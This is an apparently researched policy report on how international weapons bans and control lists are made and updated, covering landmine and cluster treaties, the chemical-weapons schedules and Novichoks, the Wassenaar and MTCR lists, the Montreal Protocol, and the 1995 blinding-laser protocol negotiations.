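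| Criterion | Undetectable fragments | Anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | No special advantage | Slow an attack and let fewer soldiers hold a long front |
| Novelty | Little use in war | In use since the American Civil War |
| Deployment | Never widespread | Very widespread |
| Medical compatibility | X-rays cannot find them, so surgeons must search | Severe injuries, often requiring amputation |
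| Disruptiveness | Low | Low |
| Notoriety | Low | High, after a campaign in the 1990s |
| Outcome | Banned by consensus in 1980 | Restricted in the CCW, banned elsewhere in 1997 |

Both accounts correctly explain the ban on the fragments. The weapon adds to a wounded soldier's suffering without helping the side that uses it, and the rule is simple. The mines are harder to explain because they were effective and widely deployed. Both features count against a ban, which fits the outcome in the CCW but not the treaty that 122 states signed a year later. Watts attributes that treaty to patient campaigning, which can make even a useful and common weapon notorious enough to ban. This is plausible, but the six criteria have no fixed weights, so someone using only the table could have predicted either result. Watts concedes that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than the weapon.

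Scharre and Lamberth explain this better, because military value can differ from one country to another. A government with no hostile neighbour could give up mines without losing much. Their emphasis on clarity also explains why the CCW's rules on mines worked so badly. Those rules allowed mines in marked or recorded minefields, and many armies did not mark or record them. In their historical survey, bans on a whole weapon generally held better than rules permitting it in some circumstances. If they are right, the veto does extra damage by pushing negotiators towards partial rules, which armies are least likely to obey in war.

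Scharre and Lamberth's account is weaker on horribleness, which nobody can measure in advance. They admit that it is unclear why poisoning is worse than many other ways of dying in war, and that old taboos partly decide the matter. This is why the two accounts disagree about gas. Watts thinks states gave up chemical weapons largely because they were not very effective. Scharre and Lamberth reply that gas does have military value, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, but that disgust and fear of retaliation outweighed this. Both accounts were built from the cases they explain, so fitting those cases is weak evidence that they would predict new ones.

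### How Ottawa and Oslo left the consensus forum

The fourteen states that had wanted a ban on mines in 1995 met campaigners alongside the CCW conference to plan their next step. The campaigners belonged to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network that six non-governmental organisations had launched in 1992. They had strong evidence of harm. Watts notes that the evidence for more than ten thousand casualties a year was reliable, but that some estimates of the number of mines in the ground were drastic exaggerations. The Nobel Committee spoke in 1997 of probably more than a hundred million.

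Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed an October 1996 conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Governments that supported the ban wrote the text, working closely with campaigners, and completed it in Oslo in September 1997. Opponents could stay away but could no longer block the others. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it entered into force in March 1999. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they may not attach reservations.

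Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions. Israel had fired as many as 4.6 million submunitions into southern Lebanon in 2006, and those that failed to explode killed perhaps 265 civilians over the next three years. When that year's CCW conference rejected a mandate to negotiate, Norway proposed separate talks. The rules for the final conference, in Dublin in May 2008, encouraged consensus but allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. Ninety-four states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Oslo that December.

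Even when no state had a veto, negotiators had to make concessions to the states they wanted to keep, and they put most of these in the definitions. The cluster treaty does not count a munition as a cluster munition if it holds fewer than ten submunitions, each weighs more than four kilograms and aims at a single target, and each can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Australia made sure this wording exempted an artillery shell it owned. The mines treaty leaves out anti-vehicle mines, even those fitted with devices that will kill a person who tampers with them. Scharre and Lamberth regard putting exceptions in the definitions as clever drafting, because the rule keeps the force of a total ban and the exceptions stay in the fine print. The cluster treaty also lets members fight alongside allies who still use the weapon, a clause that was essential to reaching agreement in Dublin.

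Leaving the CCW meant going without most of the largest military powers. China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have joined neither the mines treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. North and South Korea also stayed out of the first, and Israel out of the second. These countries hold or use a large share of the weapons concerned. According to Scharre and Lamberth, no member of the cluster munitions treaty had used the weapon by 2022, but non-members Russia, Syria and Saudi Arabia had.

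Campaigners answer that a treaty can influence countries that have not joined. The United States pledged in 2014 to stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, which gives this argument some support. But the pledge was only a national policy, and the next administration cancelled it in 2020.

The treaty has had substantial results among its members. Global Rift, citing the campaign's annual *Landmine Monitor*, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Some of these countries might have scrapped old mines anyway, but the treaty set a deadline and banned them from buying replacements.

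### What the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 show

Five countries have left the mines treaty: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia. Poland's withdrawal, the most recent, took effect on 20 February 2026. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland plans to buy a million anti-personnel mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028.

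Governments changed their view of the mines' value between 1997 and 2025, although the mines themselves stayed the same. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes Finland's decision to leave the treaty above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, drawn from the war in Ukraine. Political shifts in Finland and the United States also played a part, as did Finland's population and economy. Mines allow a small army to hold a long front, and Finland has more than 1,300 kilometres of border with Russia. This supports Scharre and Lamberth's point that the case for restraint changes over time and depends on reciprocity. They also noted that as early as 2014 Finland and Ukraine had raised the possibility of leaving. The Finnish case counts against any list of criteria that treats effectiveness as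 a fixed property of a weapon.

Opponents of such treaties can argue that members keep a ban only until they expect to need the weapon, and that seems true of these five countries. But the five gave formal notice and left openly instead of secretly rebuilding their stocks, which suggests that they took the obligation seriously. The other 162 members remain. A member may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it must wait until the war ends. Ukraine therefore cannot leave yet, and says it has "suspended" the treaty. Canada and the UN say the treaty does not allow suspension.

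It is too early to measure the effect on civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, neither of which ever joined the treaty. Finland has not yet bought its mines, so they cannot have caused the rise. Future harm is the more serious concern. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, a commentary for the British campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) warns of civilian casualties and weaker humanitarian protection generally.

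Russia, the country that the five fear most, was part of the CCW's consensus process all along and is a party to its amended protocol on mines. Its forces have still laid anti-personnel mines in Ukraine, so states were not necessarily wrong to leave that process.

The withdrawals have also caused difficulties between allies. The mines treaty forbids members to help anyone use mines and, unlike the cluster treaty, has no clause allowing them to fight alongside countries that use the banned weapon. Sweden is still a member and interprets these terms strictly. FOI expects particular difficulty between Sweden and Finland, two NATO members with extensive defence ties, once the Finnish army starts planning its minefields.

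## Which international lists do get updated, and why?

Some international lists change nearly every year. The states that coordinate their export controls revise a long list of sensitive goods each December, and the parties to the ozone treaty have repeatedly tightened its limits on harmful chemicals. The CCW is unusually slow by comparison, and its parties last agreed to ban a weapon outright in 1995.

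Part of the difference lies in the amendment rules, which determine who can block a change and who is bound by it. The table compares the CCW with two other treaties and two informal groups of governments. The treaties are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), with 35 members, does the same for missiles and drones.

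| Change | Who may propose it | Who decides | Agreement needed | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW: new protocol | Any party | Conference of states | Consensus, by practice | States that accept it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: main text | Any party | Special conference, if a third of the parties want one | Majority of all parties with no vote against, then ratification by every state that voted yes | All parties |
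| Chemical Weapons Convention: schedules | Any party | Executive Council, then all parties | No objection within 90 days; otherwise two-thirds of those voting | All parties |
| Wassenaar control lists | Any member | All members | Consensus | All members, each through its own law |
| MTCR annex | Any member | All members | Consensus | All members, each through its own law |
| Montreal Protocol: stricter limits on a listed chemical | Any party | Meeting of the parties | Consensus; failing that, two-thirds of those voting, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | All parties |
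| Montreal Protocol: new chemical | Any party | Meeting of the parties | Consensus; failing that, two-thirds of those voting, then ratification | States that ratify |

### What the chemical schedules are for

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals by their purpose, and its three schedules only guide inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the convention. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex* (2019) repeats the treaty's statement that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

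*Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. Schedule 2 covers those with some peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses widely. A state that makes a Schedule 1 chemical must describe the facility to the OPCW, announce its plans each year and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year in total for research or medicine are exempt. Governments also base their export controls on the schedules.

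Someone who poisons a person with an unlisted chemical therefore still breaks the ban, but a laboratory that makes the chemical may escape inspection. The Rome Statute's empty annex matters more, because using a weapon is a crime under that clause only if the weapon is listed in the annex.

### Two ways to amend one treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* makes it very hard to amend the main text. With 193 parties, 65 must support holding a conference and 97 must vote for the amendment there. A single vote against defeats it. The schedules have a simplified procedure:

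1. Any party sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who passes it on to the others.
2. Within 60 days the Director-General evaluates its consequences for the convention.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council, a body of 41 elected states, recommends that the parties adopt or reject it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, this takes two-thirds of all the Council's members, or 28 votes.
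4. The parties have another 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
5. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the next annual Conference of the States Parties. The Conference tries to reach consensus for 24 hours, after which two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.
6. The change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces the result.

An objection at the fourth step moves the decision to a larger body, the Conference, but does not end it. The Conference needs only 97 parties present, so 65 votes could change the list for all 193. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms that no parliament has to approve the result. A state that loses the vote cannot opt out of the new entry.

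### How Novichoks got onto the list

For 21 years nobody used this procedure. The most obvious omission from the schedules was the Novichoks, nerve agents that former Soviet scientists say the Soviet Union developed from the 1970s. Costanzi and Koblentz report that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but did not raise them in the negotiations. Naming them might have exposed intelligence sources and shown other governments a new type of poison to copy. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, adds that the OPCW's scientific advisers looked into the published claims in 2011 and could not confirm them.

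In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. On 30 June a woman in nearby Amesbury sprayed her wrists with the same agent from a discarded perfume bottle, and she died in early July. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement. Russia itself had urged the OPCW's staff at a Council meeting in April to draft a change to the schedules, but only a party to the treaty can propose one, and none did until the autumn.

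On 16 October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. They defined each family by a molecular skeleton with four positions at which the attached groups could vary, up to ten carbon atoms each. Kelle calculates how many molecules this covers, leaving out groups that contain rings. There are 879 possible carbon groups. Two of the positions can also hold a hydrogen atom, which gives 880 options for each. The other two positions are on the same nitrogen atom, where 386,760 different pairs are possible. Multiplying these numbers gives about 300 billion molecules.

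Russia answered on 30 November with five proposals. The first two covered the same families but allowed only one or two carbon atoms at each position, which reduced the number of molecules covered from 300 billion to seven. The third covered a Novichok of a different type. The fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve agents described in US Army patents from the 1980s, and the fifth covered a group of 14 substances that some publications had called Novichoks. Russia complained that the Western definition would include substances of fairly low toxicity. That was probably true, but a narrow definition makes it easy for a chemist to make an unlisted substance by changing one atom.

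The Director-General told the Council in OPCW's *Opening Remarks of the Director-General* (2019) that, before these proposals, nobody had asked to change the schedules since the convention took effect in 1997. By then the Council had recommended the Western proposal, on 14 January 2019, the last day allowed. OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019) records that the decision was by consensus and that Russia dissociated itself from it. On 25 February the Council voted down the Russian package. The OPCW's staff had found that the package's fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, reported that Russia refused to remove it.

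The two sides then disagreed over procedure. The OPCW's staff treated the failed vote as a recommendation to reject the Russian package, and started the 90-day period for objections. Russia protested in a diplomatic note (OPCW, *Request for Circulation of a Document*, 2019) that the Council had only declined to recommend adoption, and that Article XV requires a positive or a negative recommendation. Russia had a point about the wording, but the dispute made no practical difference, because on 9 April Russia objected to the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one, so both went to the Conference.

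Russia suggested merging the proposals, but the Western sponsors refused. In September Russia dropped the fifth group from its proposal. On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), a daily bulletin for campaign groups, reports that the adoption took a few seconds and that the delegates applauded.

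The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the Western proposal and 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. If nobody had objected, they would have taken effect about eight months earlier, around October 2019.

### Why Russia let the change through

Russia could delay the Western proposal but probably could not defeat it. According to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), many delegations spoke for the two proposals on the first day and none spoke openly against them. The threat of a vote was also credible, because in June 2018 a majority had outvoted Russia and others to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons. Under the procedure for amending the treaty's main text, Russia alone could have blocked the change by voting against it.

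The stakes were also low. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, and states could add one to a schedule without accusing anyone of having used it. The OPCW generally avoided the word "Novichok" in its documents on the change. Russia also gained something. Four of its five proposals went through, including the one on the American carbamates, and its ambassador could present the result as partly Russia's work. Shulgin (2019), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*, had already called Russia "an initiator" of the additions in January. The change also did not oblige Russia to account for the past. Costanzi and Koblentz note that a state need not declare a facility it has already demolished, and that in April 2018 Russia had announced the demolition of the institute where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated.

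The new entries had a gap. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was on none of the schedules, though the poisoning still broke the convention. The agent's structure combined features of two of the new entries, one of which was Russia's third proposal, covering a single molecule. Four months before the poisoning, Costanzi and Koblentz had advised the parties to widen that entry and to add a closely related family, which the Navalny agent appears to fit. Kelle concludes that no list of chemicals can ever be complete.

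### Wassenaar and intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded COCOM, the Cold War body through which Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Governments agreed to create the new organisation in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia, once the target of the controls, joined with the same veto as every other member.

Listing an item under the Wassenaar Arrangement restricts a government less than banning a weapon does. Companies need a licence to export a listed item, and their government may grant it. The Arrangement is not a treaty, and each member puts the lists into its own law. This helps explain how the members could revise the lists almost every year even though they decide by consensus.

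In December 2013, after reports that European firms had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, the members added an entry on "intrusion software". The term meant software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections to take or change data or make the machine run someone else's instructions. The entry restricted the systems for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

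Security researchers objected that the definition described much of their own work. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often proves it by writing code that exploits the flaw, then sends the code to the manufacturer, which may be abroad. On a plain reading, that researcher was exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that test their customers' defences use the same methods as attackers, and a multinational company could need a licence to discuss a flaw with its own foreign staff. In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the entry, received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the draft. The European Union had already put the entry into force.

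The members had to reach consensus again to correct the text. The United States asked for changes in 2016 and got only some of them. In December 2017 the members exempted information exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and narrowed the wording on systems that control intrusion software. American rules based on the corrected entry took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. A consensus rule makes it almost as hard to repair a badly drafted entry as to add a new one.

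Since 2022, the war in Ukraine has made it harder to update the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that a Russian veto has blocked several additions. The members still agree on less sensitive matters. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists changes to the entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, and the removal of some underwater lights that no longer have military significance.

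Governments that want stricter controls have bypassed the veto. In September 2024 the United States introduced its own controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, with easier terms for countries that adopted equivalent rules. In September 2026 the European Commission added items to the EU's list, including chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the update combined the 2025 decisions of three export-control groups with extra commitments EU states had accepted within Wassenaar.

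WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) describes the more radical idea of a "Wassenaar minus one". Members act by consensus, so Russia could presumably veto its own expulsion, and the others would have to set up a new group. For now, parallel national controls are easier because a government can license its own exports without anyone's permission, although its companies lose sales if foreign competitors remain free to sell.

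### Changing the missile rules without an amendment

The MTCR began in 1987 as an agreement among Japan and six Western governments. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members agreed that they would normally refuse to export these to anyone. In 1987 a drone of that size was in practice a kind of cruise missile, which flies to its target and does not come back.

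Large reusable drones, such as the American Reaper, also meet the definition. The United States tried for several years to persuade the other members to relax the rule for slow drones but could not get consensus. In July 2020 it announced that it would stop applying the presumption of refusal to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. In 2025 it decided to treat large military drones as aircraft, comparable to crewed fighters, instead of as missile systems, though the text of the annex had not changed.

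Supporters of the change argue that the old rule no longer served its purpose. China, which is not an MTCR member, sold armed drones to Middle Eastern countries that the United States had turned away, so the United States lost sales without keeping the weapons out of the region. Critics answer that any member, including Russia, can likewise decide for itself what counts as a missile, even for a system that the United States wants to keep restricted. No court or inspectorate can rule on these interpretations.

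The American move shows a weakness of consensus lists. When members cannot change an outdated entry, those that find it burdensome may reinterpret it on their own. Practice then changes without an amendment, so a count of amendments would miss the change.

### Does the Montreal Protocol's rule explain its success?

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a list that keeps up with science. In 1987 its parties agreed to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990, after new evidence of ozone loss, they decided to phase out all five by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

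They did this through a procedure called adjustment. Parties receive a proposal at least six months before they meet. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, normally six months after the UN circulates it, without ratification or a right to opt out.

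Few treaties give a majority so much power. Yet the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so majority voting has mattered only as a threat, if at all. Their agreement has other explanations. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them and was developing substitutes. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and a fund paid to convert their factories. Armies could keep using recycled stocks of halons, a related group of chemicals, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft.

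The Montreal Protocol's history allows a rough test of how much the two-thirds rule matters, because the same rule has applied to easy and hard cases. Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, had no good substitute for some crops. Developed countries were due to give it up in 2005, but strawberry and tomato growers in the United States resisted, and the parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting in 2004 to settle the exemptions. For 2005 the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 use, and it kept asking for smaller ones for over a decade. The other parties could have used the two-thirds rule throughout, but they chose to bargain.

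Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. From 2009 to 2016, the parties argued over whether to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. India, China and several Gulf states resisted until they won later deadlines. More than 160 states then ratified the amendment, though none had to. Earlier amendments were ratified more slowly, and the last of them did not bind every party until 2014, fifteen years after its adoption. By contrast, a 2007 adjustment that sped up the phase-out of another group of chemicals bound every party within eight months.

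The rule therefore explains how quickly the limits changed better than it explains why states agreed to change them. Under either procedure, states accepted cuts they could afford and fought over those they could not. Once they had agreed, adjustment spared them years of waiting for parliaments to ratify the change and left no party bound by an older, weaker limit.

The parties also chose deliberately which questions to open to a majority vote. Under the Montreal Protocol, they can be outvoted on how fast to give up a listed chemical, but not on whether to list a new one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a majority can add a chemical to the schedules, but only because every party has already promised not to use any chemical as a weapon. The governments that negotiated the CCW had made no such promise about conventional weapons in general, so joining each new protocol means giving up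 something they are still free to keep.

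## How was the ban on blinding lasers negotiated?

A conference in Vienna adopted the ban on blinding lasers, the fourth protocol to the CCW, on 13 October 1995. Sweden had first proposed a ban in 1973, but delegates did not start negotiating the wording until January 1995. They settled the most disputed article in a single evening. The fullest accounts come from Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the ICRC, and Ann Peters, who represented Human Rights Watch. Both took part in the talks and wanted a stronger text. Doswald-Beck noted in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that no comprehensive official record of the talks yet existed, so the history relies heavily on their accounts.

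Peters (1996) explains in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that the eye's lens focuses visible and near-infrared laser light on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, where even a low-energy beam can cause permanent damage in a fraction of a second. Binoculars collect more of the beam and make the injury worse. Many ordinary military lasers, such as rangefinders and the devices that mark targets for guided bombs, can do the same damage, so every draft of the ban had to distinguish lasers built to blind from those that might blind by accident.

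### From science fiction to four meetings of experts

The government experts who discussed lasers in the 1970s had little information about them, and some thought such weapons unlikely in the near future.

Sweden tried again in 1986, together with Switzerland, at the International Conference of the Red Cross, a periodic meeting of governments and Red Cross societies. Their draft resolution stated that using lasers to blind soldiers "may be considered already prohibited" by existing law. A few states that wanted such weapons objected. Most other states had never heard of the weapons and thought they were science fiction, so there was little debate. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden also raised the subject at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

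The US Army had a legal argument against the Swedish view. In 1988 its lawyers concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser would not cause unnecessary suffering. They reasoned that blinding was more humane than the injuries comparable weapons cause, and that wounds often outlast a war.

The ICRC began searching military journals for signs that anyone was developing blinding lasers, and found enough to convene four expert meetings. At the first, in June 1989, laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers considered whether armies were likely to acquire the weapons and whether the law already forbade them, and decided that the questions needed more study. The second meeting, in the early summer of 1990, examined the technology and the injuries. According to Peters, the evidence from the meetings showed that a laser able to disable a sensor could also damage an eye, and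 that nobody could guarantee a laser that would only dazzle, since a beam that dazzles at long range can blind somebody closer.

Participants at the third meeting, in November 1990, compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. That argument is decisive only if the alternative to the laser is death. Peters reports that rifles and similar weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) adds that about one casualty in ten is permanently disabled and 60 per cent recover completely. On these rough figures, for every hundred casualties, replacing the rifle with a laser that blinded everyone it hit would save about 25 lives and permanently disable about 60 people who would otherwise have recovered. Campaigners also doubted that lasers would replace rifles, since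 a newly blinded soldier is easy to shoot.

In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries attended the fourth meeting in a personal capacity to discuss the law. They disagreed about whether the rule against unnecessary suffering already covered blinding lasers, but the great majority wanted a specific treaty rule and thought a new CCW protocol was the best place for it. Doswald-Beck also found it hard to persuade many officials that the law limited what an army could do to enemy soldiers. They readily accepted limits that protected civilians, but blinding lasers were neither indiscriminate nor lethal.

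The ICRC drafted a resolution condemning blinding as a method of warfare for the next Red Cross conference, due in Budapest at the end of 1991. That conference did not meet until December 1995.

### A place on the agenda of a landmine conference

Concern about landmines gave supporters of a laser ban their opportunity. France asked in February 1993 for a conference to review the CCW, and 29 parties made the same request in a letter in December. They wanted to tighten the protocol on mines, and most did not want discussion of another weapon to distract the delegates. Sweden pressed until the letter included a sentence allowing experts to consider "any other proposal" once they had made significant progress on mines. Neither the letter nor the General Assembly resolution that followed mentioned lasers.

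The group of government experts preparing the conference set aside one session of its third meeting, in August 1994, for possible new protocols. Sweden proposed banning the use of laser beams against people with the "intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight. The ICRC's broader text prohibited blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, and separately banned the use of laser weapons against eyesight. Of the thirteen countries that spoke, twelve, including Russia, approved of a ban on using lasers to blind. Many of them insisted that the wording protect rangefinders and target markers.

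The group had expected to meet three times but added a fourth meeting in January 1995 because the talks on mines were going slowly. There, delegates negotiated the text on lasers for the first time. Twenty-five countries now supported a protocol. Several of them could not accept the ICRC's idea of banning blinding without naming a weapon, which would have worked almost like a general rule, and wanted an entry on lasers instead.

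The chairman drafted three articles that banned using laser beams to blind people as a method of warfare, banned the use of lasers "primarily designed to blind", and exempted incidental blinding. France and Britain, though among the 25 supporters, feared that under this draft soldiers who used ordinary lasers might be accused of deliberate blinding. France also wanted to keep using lasers to detect enemy optical instruments.

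Only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits" (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). The review conference was likely to require consensus, so the US objection alone could have stopped the protocol.

### Two weapons and a change of policy in Washington

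The ICRC was by then campaigning outside the negotiations. In September 1994 it had published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The World Medical Association and the Blinded Veterans Association, among others, joined its call for a ban. In June 1995 the Organisation of African Unity endorsed a protocol. So did the European Parliament, by 247 votes to three, in a resolution that also dealt with landmines.

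The weapons themselves did as much to persuade governments that the problem was real. In March 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, showed a "Portable Laser Disturber" called the ZM-87 at arms fairs in Manila and Abu Dhabi. It weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod. According to its sales sheet, one of its main uses was to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and it could cause eye injuries at a range of two to three kilometres.

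The American weapon closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a 19-kilogram laser mounted on an M16 rifle. The army described it as a device for jamming and suppressing enemy sights and sensors, although army documents showed that it could burn a human retina from about 900 metres. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) explains why the army's description was misleading. A laser aimed at a camera overloads the sensor without harming the eyes of a soldier watching on a screen, but a laser aimed at binoculars or a gunsight passes through the glass and burns the user's retina.

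That report, published in May 1995, identified ten American laser weapon programmes, most of them unknown to the public and much of Congress. Some had been cancelled, but five laser weapons existed as prototypes. By one estimate, the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons over two decades without fully fielding any.

Doswald-Beck credits the report, the press coverage and further contacts by the ICRC with prompting a high-level Pentagon review. Arkin, who worked as a consultant to Human Rights Watch, also points to an episode in Somalia in early 1995, when American forces brought experimental lasers there and their commander, Anthony Zinni, refused to let his troops use them to dazzle or temporarily blind anyone. The two explanations are compatible, since both sets of events showed that the Pentagon had no policy on using such weapons.

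Members of Congress also pressed for a ban. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums wrote to President Clinton and to the cabinet in the winter of 1994–95. Clinton replied in February that negotiations on lasers risked diverting attention from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing because the three were leading campaigners against mines. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress (48 by Human Rights Watch's count) sent a further letter to the defence secretary, William Perry, warning that it would not be enough to ban lasers "designed" for use against people, since almost any military laser could damage sight.

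On 1 September, three weeks before the Vienna conference, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban them. Perry had found little support for blinding among senior officers, and Jan Lodal, a deputy undersecretary, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

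The day before the announcement, the army had awarded a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training versions, the start of a programme to buy about 2,500. Human Rights Watch therefore suspected that officials had limited the policy to "unenhanced" vision to protect the LCMS, whose official targets were optical devices. That may have been the drafters' intention, but on 5 October, as delegates in Vienna were finishing the protocol, the Pentagon ordered the army to end the programme.

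### The bargaining in Vienna

The conference opened on 25 September and gave the laser protocol to a committee under a German ambassador, Wolfgang Hoffmann. He set aside four half-day sessions for it because the conference was mainly about mines. By Arkin's count, 37 states already supported a ban. China had taken no position, but announced at the first session that it was ready to negotiate. Most of the remaining disagreement was about the protocol's scope, which changed considerably from the January draft.

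| Issue | Draft of January 1995 | Protocol of October 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned weapon | Lasers "primarily designed" to blind | Lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, even if they have other functions |
| Blinding people with other lasers | Banned as a method of warfare | States must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid it |
| Incidental blinding | Exempt | Exempt, including when the laser's target is optical equipment |
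| Meaning of blindness | Not defined | Irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, with a numerical threshold |
| Transfer | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Production | In brackets, meaning undecided | Not banned |

The American delegation brought the Pentagon's phrase "specifically designed" to Vienna. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. Britain preferred "primarily", the word in the draft. The Americans said that their term already covered a weapon for which blinding was only one function. The wording mattered because several of the new lasers could attack both sensors and eyes. The ICRC's delegate argued against relying on an ambiguous word that would be hard to translate, and urged the committee to write the American explanation into the article. After consulting their capitals, governments agreed to ban lasers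 designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

The phrase "unenhanced vision" also came from the Pentagon. The American delegation explained that it meant the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, and that it excluded lasers used against optical systems. The protocol identifies the weapon by the purpose of its design. This resembles the general-purpose criterion, but the protocol covers only one kind of weapon. Nobody proposed to define the weapon by its power or wavelength. That definition would have taken a long time to write and might not have worked, because some rangefinders have much the same specifications as laser weapons.

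Austria proposed the ban on transfers, arguing that a party to the protocol might otherwise give the weapon to a state outside it, which could then use it. Most delegations agreed, but several doubted that there was time to negotiate the point, and the outcome was still uncertain on 3 October. By the final session two days later, those delegations had received new instructions, and Article 1 forbids parties to transfer the weapons "to any State or non-State entity". Peters and Goldblat describe the protocol as the first treaty to ban both the use and the transfer of a particular conventional weapon.

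A ban on production failed. Ten states wanted one and four spoke against it, arguing that it would require verification and that the committee had no time to work out how to verify it. Hoffmann also thought it would need intrusive inspections. The ten had to settle for a line in the committee's report about returning to the subject at a later conference.

### From the soldier's duty to the state's

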